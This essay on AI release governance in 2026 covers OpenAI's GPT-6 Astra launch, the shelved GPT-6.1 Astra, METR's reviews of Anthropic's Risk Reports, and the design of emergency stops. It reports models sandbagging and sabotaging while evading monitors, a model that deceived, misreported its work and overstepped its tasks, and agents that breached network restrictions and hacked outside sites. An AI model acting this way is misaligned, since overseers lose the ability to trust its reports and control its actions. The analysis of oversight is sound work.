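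On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, a threshold the company had never applied before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model in September.

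By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, it built an attack that broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

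OpenAI then judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added a system to monitor Astra's reasoning and stop suspicious actions, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

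OpenAI's board committee could have halted Astra's release and evidently did not. OpenAI had earlier promised that the committee would approve the framework setting the launch criteria. But neither of the company's two main announcements about the model's safety describes the committee's review, so outsiders can't tell how closely the committee examined the model or whether it asked for changes.

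The people who approved the release also had to weigh unfavourable evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without detection and sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI said it had seen this behaviour mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the approval depend on Astra's good behaviour in tests, because monitoring, one of the main backup safeguards, had become weaker.

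A perfect test result also doesn't prove that failures are rare. If OpenAI had run 100 independent simulations (an invented number) and seen no attacks, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main technical document about the model, to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The company also clarified how the Hugging Face simulation was related to Astra's training. The public did not know all this before the release, though the approvers may have.

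The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These attacks involve tampering with software that other people rely on. OpenAI, however, had described Astra as its most aligned model to date. Both findings could be true because they come from different tests, which is a good reason to have more than one organisation design the tests.

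The US government also reviewed Astra before its release, through a voluntary process that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* notes that the White House has not published the rules for these reviews. It is unclear whether officials could have objected, or what would have happened if they had.

On 9 September, OpenAI's controlling foundation added Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. This gave the committee another member who can judge technical evidence independently. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thought that outsiders should judge developers by verifiable behaviour and results. By that standard, the Astra approval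 was only partly convincing, because OpenAI delayed the model and published unflattering results, but outsiders cannot verify the committee's part in those decisions.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it would not release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI cancelled the release because, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking for permission.

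GPT-6.1 Astra was better in that it was less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off, since a model that persists through obstacles may also ignore limits it should respect. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work honestly.

The decision fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. But it doesn't test the hardest part of that promise, which is acting on testers' unease without measurements. The testers had only a feeling that something was wrong in 2025, but in 2026 they had measurements, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company would have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without them.

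Cancelling this model was also cheaper than cancelling its predecessor would have been. OpenAI had just released a flagship model and planned to use the same base model for further training, so it kept much of its investment. According to thezvi, Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users. Because the cancellation suited both the safety team and the product team, it provides little evidence about what happens when they disagree.

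OpenAI did not say who made the decision. Jain explained it to reporters, which suggests that the safety team's view mattered, but doesn't show who had the authority to decide. OpenAI has since been clearer about approvals for training. Its plans for safety cases list sign-offs by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The blogger thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the approvers don't all come from one level of management. Under Sah and Stiglitz's model, more approvers would also block more sound training runs, so the additional sign-offs might be best reserved for the few largest runs.

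The cancellation applied only to the public release. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, and that most recent incidents with OpenAI's agents happened during the company's own evaluations. Jain said that development must be safe too, but that the bar was "extremely high" for models that users receive. Even if a deceptive model is never released, it may still have access to the company's code and computers.

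News coverage made the case look more dramatic than it was. OpenAI had also paused training on its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, and a radio interviewer treated the pause and the cancellation as a single decision about one model (*WBOI's OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*). OpenAI said the incident involved a different model. In the same interview, Toner, who has since left OpenAI's board, said there is no settled science of developing AI safely and each company weighs the evidence in its own way. Two careful companies could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same GPT-6.1 Astra results.

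### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has let outsiders check its approvals in more detail. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, which gives the company's argument that the risks from its models are acceptable. METR has reviewed parts of both reports that Anthropic published in 2026.

The first review, in May, covered the risk that AI could dangerously speed up research and development. Anthropic had called the risk of catastrophe from this "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A reviewer can reject the argument for a conclusion and still think the conclusion is probably true, so METR's objection does not mean it found the risk to be high.

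In its second report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, points out that the company also admitted it had failed to notice a gap in a filter against help with chemical and biological weapons for eleven months. Anyone who approved a release during those months may have relied on a safeguard that only partly worked.

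Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review of the misalignment section by Claude, the company's own AI model. Claude may catch errors in the argument, but its review can't count as an independent check because the section is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

METR's review of the same section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders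 would suppose.

If METR had only been able to vote yes or no, its answer would have looked like an endorsement. The reasons matter more than the answer here because limited capability is a protection that disappears as models improve. An executive who read only the conclusion might approve the next model on the same grounds, just as they stopped being true.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and they described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and the reviewers said that the company's comments did not change their conclusions. The review came more than two months after the public report, when Anthropic had already decided to use and release the models.

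METR had much better access for its next review, in November, including extensive data that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Such thresholds are meant to prompt action before a risk becomes serious, so the company can already be late in responding even if the overall rating of "low" is correct.

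Anthropic announced closer access for METR before the October review appeared, but the reviewers had taken on the work under the earlier terms. The new arrangement gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to Anthropic's systems similar to that of its own risk staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company gave up its right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may disclose the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified.

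Critics doubt that better access makes METR independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check.

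Those ties could make METR's researchers more lenient, or lead them to share Anthropic's blind spots. METR criticised the company's reasoning in all three of its published reviews, which is evidence against extreme leniency. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR cannot stop a release and Anthropic can withdraw its access. The two executives who approve the Risk Reports could read every criticism and go ahead anyway, though they would now know that METR could tell the public.

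## Emergency action with notification afterwards

METR took weeks to review Anthropic's reports, and even a quick approval can take hours. If a model already seems to be causing harm, an engineer may have to choose between stopping it without permission and waiting to reach someone with authority.

### When acting first is worth the cost

Suppose an engineer on night duty sees signs that a model is attacking computers outside the company. Only the chief executive, who is on a plane for the next four hours, can order a shutdown. The engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the attack is real and a 90% chance that the monitoring software is wrong. A real attack would do $1 million of damage an hour, and stopping the model needlessly would waste $200,000 of work (these numbers are invented too).

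Let p be the chance that the danger is real, h the harm per hour, t the hours until someone can approve a stop, and c the cost of a needless stop. Waiting costs p·h·t on average, because harm occurs only if the danger is real. Acting at once costs (1 − p)·c on average, because the stop is wasted only if the danger is not real. The engineer should therefore act before approval when

p·h·t > (1 − p)·c

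With a four-hour wait, the left side is $400,000 and the right side is $180,000, so the engineer should stop the model. If the chief executive could answer in one hour, the left side would fall to $100,000, and waiting would be better. The two sides are equal at a wait of 1.8 hours.

The engineer's 10% is a guess, but it doesn't have to be precise. Solving for p shows that acting is better whenever p is above c / (c + h·t), which is about 5% for a four-hour wait and 17% for a one-hour wait.

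The rule assumes that harm builds up steadily, that stopping the model ends it immediately, and that the chief executive will make the right decision once reached. It leaves out the cost of stopping a model that really is dangerous, because the company would have to pay it anyway once the chief executive approved the stop.

It also treats c as fixed, however long the stop lasts. This is reasonable if most of the cost comes from ruining an experiment. But if a needless stop costs $50,000 for every hour until the chief executive lets work resume, the costs of waiting and stopping are both proportional to the waiting time, so it cancels out. Each hour of waiting costs $100,000 on average and each hour of stopping costs $45,000, so the engineer should act even if the chief executive is only ten minutes away.

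Some harm happens all at once. If a real attack had a 1% chance each hour of causing a $1 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $10 million an hour, and even a one-hour wait would be too long.

Acting first and notifying afterwards works poorly for actions that nobody can reverse. A chief executive who gets off a flight and disagrees with a pause can restart the model, but can't recover files that the engineer has deleted. If a pause is enough to contain the danger, the engineer doesn't need the power to delete anything, and the company can decide later whether to delete files.

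Loosening a safeguard needs a different calculation because the action itself creates the danger. Suppose that loosening a weapons filter four hours early would bring in $20,000 of sales but carry a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100,000, five times the gain, and restoring the old setting in the morning would not undo any harm already done. The company would also keep the sales while outsiders suffered most of the damage, so the person deciding has a reason to underestimate the risk.

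### Emergency powers in four other fields

A US nuclear reactor's licence includes technical specifications, such as which cooling equipment must be working. In an emergency, the safest action may break one of these rules. The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) therefore lets staff depart from them if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and if no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent.

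Even then, paragraph (y) requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone carries it out. This doesn't guarantee a second opinion, because the senior operator may be the one who proposed it. But a senior operator is always on site while the reactor is running, so approval takes minutes at most. The regulators kept the approver and made the wait for approval very short. An AI company could do the same by always having a safety officer on duty who can approve an urgent change to a safeguard.

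A pilot has more freedom. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, 14 CFR 91.3 allows the pilot in command to break any of the general flight rules without asking anyone, but only as far as the emergency requires. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may request a written report afterwards, and separate rules require airline pilots to send one within ten days of returning to their home base.

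In IT departments, an urgent repair to a live system is called an emergency change. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, suggests a faster route in which a small group or an authorised manager approves the repair, often with less testing than usual, and staff finish the paperwork later. ITIL leaves the deadlines to each company.

The EU's AI Act has the strictest follow-up requirement. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Where national law allows these uses, police need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In a justified emergency they can start without approval, but must request it within 24 hours.

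| Field | Who may act | Limits | Who is told, and how soon | If the action is later refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Plant staff, once a licensed senior operator approves | Immediately needed to protect the public, with no equally good permitted action apparent | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, within an hour, and in writing within 60 days | The regulator can penalise the plant if the conditions were not met |
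| US aviation | The pilot in command | Only as far as the emergency requires | Air traffic control as soon as possible, if the pilot departs from its instructions, and the FAA in writing on request | The FAA can suspend or revoke the pilot's licence |
| IT services | Staff, once an emergency group or authorised manager approves | Urgent repairs, as the company defines them | The usual change managers, by a deadline the company sets | Staff reverse the change if they can |
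| Live facial recognition by EU police | Police, where national law allows it | A few serious purposes, in a justified emergency | A court or independent authority, within 24 hours | Police must stop at once and delete the data and results |

Only the police rule requires approval afterwards every time. The nuclear regulator learns of a departure within the hour, but a reactor operator can't undo having opened a valve, so a regulator that disapproves can only impose a penalty. Facial recognition may continue for days, so a court that refuses approval can still stop it.

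Deleting the results also removes much of the benefit of acting without permission, although officers may still remember where they saw a suspect. An AI company could apply the same idea by requiring a researcher who gives a model internet access without approval to discard the experiment's results. The police rule has a gap, because its 24-hour deadline covers only the request. The Act sets no deadline for the court's answer, though national law may. A company should set deadlines for both the request and the answer, or a busy reviewer could leave an unapproved change in place for weeks.

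In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, has refused to excuse pilots whose own carelessness created the emergency. Similarly, an engineering lead who leaves a filter change until the night before a launch shouldn't be able to use emergency powers to get it through.

### Hospital records: when the exception becomes routine

Hospitals limit which patient records each employee can open. But a doctor treating an unconscious stranger can't wait for permission, so many systems let staff override the limits. This is known as "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. These systems log each override so that somebody can review it later.

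In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined how hospital staff in central Norway used this power. In a single month, over 40% of the system's users used it, opening the records of more than half of the patients in the logs. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this was too frequent and widespread to count as an exception.

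It also made auditing impractical, so anybody snooping on a neighbour would have been very hard to find. Staff created almost 300,000 log entries that month. Checking each for one minute would take about 5,000 hours, a month's work for some 30 full-time auditors. Many of the entries would have been of little use anyway, because staff had chosen a ready-made reason or typed something uninformative.

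The study can't show how many of these overrides were improper. Many were probably legitimate, since patients move between wards and doctors ask colleagues for advice, and the ordinary rules didn't fully allow for this. When staff did give useful reasons, these showed where the hospitals could extend normal access and so have fewer exceptions to review.

A hospital can also make people think harder before they override a limit. Ferreira and colleagues (2006) described a system at a university hospital in Porto that kept evidence of each override so that the user could not later deny it. More than 500 doctors used the record system daily. Such evidence discourages casual snooping, but it is of little use if nobody has time to read it.

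The same drift could easily happen at an AI company. If approval for a looser filter takes two weeks and customers are complaining, engineers will be tempted to call every change urgent. Managers who discover this should ask whether routine changes need faster approval before they punish the engineers. A safety officer could prevent most of the false emergencies by approving a range of settings in advance.

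### Knight Capital: when stopping takes too long

Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A few days before, a technician had missed one of Knight's eight servers when installing new trading software, according to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

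When the market opened, the eighth server began running code that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The code kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. Knight's system made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

Starting about 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

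According to the SEC, Knight's technology staff spent the 45 minutes trying to find and fix the fault while the system kept trading. The firm lacked adequate written procedures for a serious technical incident. At one point, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse because those servers then began running the old code too.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so five more minutes of diagnosis cost about $50 million. Suppose that cutting the system off from the market needlessly would have cost $5 million (an invented figure). By the act-or-wait rule, staff should have cut it off before spending those five minutes if they thought the chance of a real fault was at least 10%.

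Waiting for an explanation can therefore do as much damage as waiting for a signature. A rule that lets an engineer stop a system "in an emergency" should make clear that the engineer doesn't need to know the cause. It should also treat an emergency repair differently from an emergency stop. Removing the new software from the seven servers looked like a safe return to an earlier version, but it spread the fault. Disconnecting the servers would have been cruder but much safer.

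### OpenAI's fast track and its two pauses

OpenAI has published more than most AI developers about how it stops its own models, partly because it had to stop them repeatedly in 2026. It paused them after agents got around network restrictions and, in August, after the warning about Astra.

OpenAI's oldest emergency procedure is a fast track in the Preparedness Framework. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, staff can ask the Safety Advisory Group to consider a report urgently, and the group's chair coordinates with the company's leaders on an immediate response. The fast track speeds up the leaders' decision, but it doesn't give an engineer permission to act without one.

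In July, OpenAI took a broader approach and stopped its most advanced models from producing output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then examined these jobs one at a time and let each resume once the job had suitable protections. OpenAI announced the later two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August. Many jobs involving Astra were still paused then, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. A general stop also interrupts the research most likely to fix the problem, and giving safety work priority reduces that interruption.

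OpenAI's announcement did not name the person who ordered the pause. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. Ending a pause on a condition like this is safer than setting an end date, because a date can arrive before anyone has fixed the problem. The condition also gives researchers a strong reason to help fix it.

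Outsiders disagreed about whether the company acted soon enough. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models might already have crossed the company's own red lines. OpenAI warned about Astra in August. The framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model only once the company decides that the model has reached that level. The halt can therefore come late, and the company has a commercial reason to delay the decision.

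Anthropic weighed similar risks and reached a different conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that, a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. The companies had different models and safeguards, so both could have been right. But each also made its own estimates of p, h and c in the act-or-wait rule, and no outsider could check them.

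### Alert targets and the 2.5-hour run

OpenAI's August announcement also set time limits for smaller stops. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

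This default puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which NASA's managers failed to do with Columbia. It also means that a model could act for about an hour after the system first detected a problem, even if everyone met their targets. That might be acceptable for an agent slowly probing a network, but not for one that could steal valuable files in five minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it was watching, though this varied a lot between jobs.

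The following month, staff took far longer than the target to stop a run. On 20 September, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but in the confusion it continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV reports that staff had to shut it down by hand. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

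If the alert was in the highest category, OpenAI's August rule would have required a pause about two hours earlier. OpenAI hasn't explained the confusion in detail, but paging three teams creates a risk that each will expect another to stop the run. People may also have assumed that nothing was wrong because the automatic system hadn't stopped it. Naming one person on each shift who must either stop the run or record why it is safe would address both problems.

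On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a system that pages someone on call and can pause the run automatically. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a more detailed account in Chinese, explains that a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

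That rule wouldn't have stopped the September run, because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert within minutes, and acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has seen it. The August rule is better because the run has to pause unless somebody establishes that the alarm is false.

If staff discover something that undermines a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the guidelines also require them to follow a plan to pause every run that depends on that case. Any of the senior leaders who review a safety case before training can veto the run alone. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, so they don't settle who may withdraw a model that employees or customers are using.

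Some stops are routine enough to leave to the person using the model. For a model built for long tasks, OpenAI used a monitor that could pause an employee's session and let the employee decide whether to continue. This saves time when the monitor flags an ordinary coding task by mistake. It would work badly for a serious alert, because the employee wants the task finished and may know little about the danger.

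### The 35-second halt

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, its system for checking that research jobs still have permission to use a model. *Control Room* reports that a model's output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. The delay occurs because servers temporarily store earlier permissions to avoid checking every request, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

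Either a researcher or an automated monitor can order a halt, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. This follows the principle that stopping should need only one person, and goes further because an automated halt needs no one. OpenAI hasn't published how many researchers can order a halt, or whether an executive can restart a job that one of them has stopped.

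The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. A 35-second halt would have helped a great deal in September if the monitor had been allowed to order it and had done so immediately, but very little if staff had still taken as long to decide.

A halt stops only the model's output. CIOL notes that the rest of the research job may keep running, so a program the model had already started might also continue, depending on where it was running. Staff may therefore need to cut network access as well.

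Researchers change their experiments constantly, so OpenAI put its halt mechanism, Control Room, in the shared software that runs the models. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the company also continually searches for model servers on which someone has disabled Control Room, by accident or on purpose. A researcher would find Control Room harder to get around than xAI's review of prompt changes, which an employee could bypass because it depended on staff following the rule.

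OpenAI has not released figures on how often anyone uses the system or how many halts turn out to be false alarms, so outsiders can tell that the system allows fast halts but not whether staff are willing to use it.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

When an AI emergency causes serious harm, the developer may also have to inform a regulator. California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice set different deadlines for the first report.

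| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days, to the AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days, to the AI Office |
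| EU Code | A death | 10 days, to the AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days, to the AI Office |

Under the EU Code, the company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect in January.

These deadlines are much longer than the nuclear industry's one hour. A reactor operator knows immediately that the plant has departed from its licence, but an AI developer may need days to work out whether its model contributed to an attack on somebody else's computers. Still, a regulator who hears about an ongoing incident after 15 days can do little except investigate.

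The notification period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident (in California) or becomes aware that its model was involved (under the EU Code), which can be long after the incident took place. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an incident involving an OpenAI agent and an Australian government website took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI identified it on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after that. California's deadline may not have applied, because the incident may not have met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. But even a 24-hour deadline, if it ran from discovery, would not have required a report before August.

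SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most successful emergency stops. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an engineer stops a dangerous run in time, the company may have nothing to report, even though other developers could learn a lot from the near miss.

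In September, OpenAI promised to fill some of this gap by voluntarily disclosing cases of unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and unplanned coordination between AI systems, even if they harmed nobody. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the promise covers incidents at every stage from development to public use. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Publishing near misses is valuable, but the company still chooses which events qualify, and it could miss or leave out cases in which its own staff reacted slowly.

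### Writing an emergency rule

An AI company's emergency rule should start with a short list of permitted actions. The engineer on duty could pause a model, cut its network access or tighten a filter, but could not delete files, loosen a safeguard or restart anything. The trigger should be something the engineer can observe, such as a priority alert that nobody has shown to be false within ten minutes. If the trigger were "serious risk", people could end up arguing during the emergency about whether it had been met.

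A tighter filter can also hurt people, for example if it blocks a hospital's urgent questions. If staff need to loosen a safeguard to prevent immediate harm, a safety officer on duty should have to approve the change, as a senior operator would at a nuclear plant. Covering this role around the clock might take four or five people, which a small developer may not be able to afford. A small developer could instead leave the safeguard alone and send affected customers to a backup service.

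An emergency loosening of a filter should expire automatically, perhaps after four hours, because the risk falls when the old filter comes back. An emergency stop should last until someone approves a restart. If it expired on a timer, a possibly dangerous model would start running again without anyone deciding that it should. To prevent a needless stop from lasting for weeks, the company could require a decision within 24 hours and send the case to a more senior reviewer if the first one misses that deadline.

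The engineer should tell the safety officer within minutes and the chief executive within an hour. The deadline should be a number, because a word such as "promptly", which Anthropic uses for telling its board about approved Risk Reports, leaves room for delay. The message can be very short. The engineer should write down the reasons before stopping the model, or record a voice note while stopping it if there isn't time to write, so that the reasons aren't invented afterwards.

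Someone who neither took the emergency action nor runs the affected project should then review the action. The reviewer needs the original logs, so the company should store them where nobody can edit them. OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents did, and the orders people gave should have the same protection.

The reviewer should decide separately whether the stop should continue and whether the engineer acted reasonably on the information available at the time. A reviewer may be right both to restart the model and to praise the engineer for stopping it. If the company treats every restart as a criticism of the engineer, engineers will learn to delay emergency stops.

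They will need this protection often, because a good emergency rule produces many needless stops. In the earlier example, the engineer was right to stop the model with only a 10% chance of real danger. In ten such cases, engineers should expect nine false alarms, costing $1.8 million in total, and one necessary stop, saving $4 million. A manager who looked only at the outcomes would think the engineers were wrong nine times out of ten.

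US aviation encourages honest reports through a well-established confidential system run by NASA. A pilot who files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, though crimes, accidents and deliberate violations don't qualify. An AI company could similarly promise not to punish anyone who stops a model in good faith and reports it on time. Such a promise is especially important at OpenAI, where company guidelines hold the senior leaders of a training run accountable for incidents in their performance reviews. That should encourage leaders to prevent incidents, but it could also lead them to discourage their staff from declaring one.

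The company should count how often staff use the emergency power and send the figures to the board every quarter. Thirty emergency changes in a month would suggest that, as in the Norwegian hospitals, staff are using the exception to avoid a slow or badly designed process. A year with no stops is harder to interpret, because staff may have had no reason to stop anything or may have been afraid to, so the board should also see how many priority alerts ended without a stop and how long each decision took. Every few months, the company could rehearse a stop on a harmless model without warning the night shift, and time it from the first alert to the last output.
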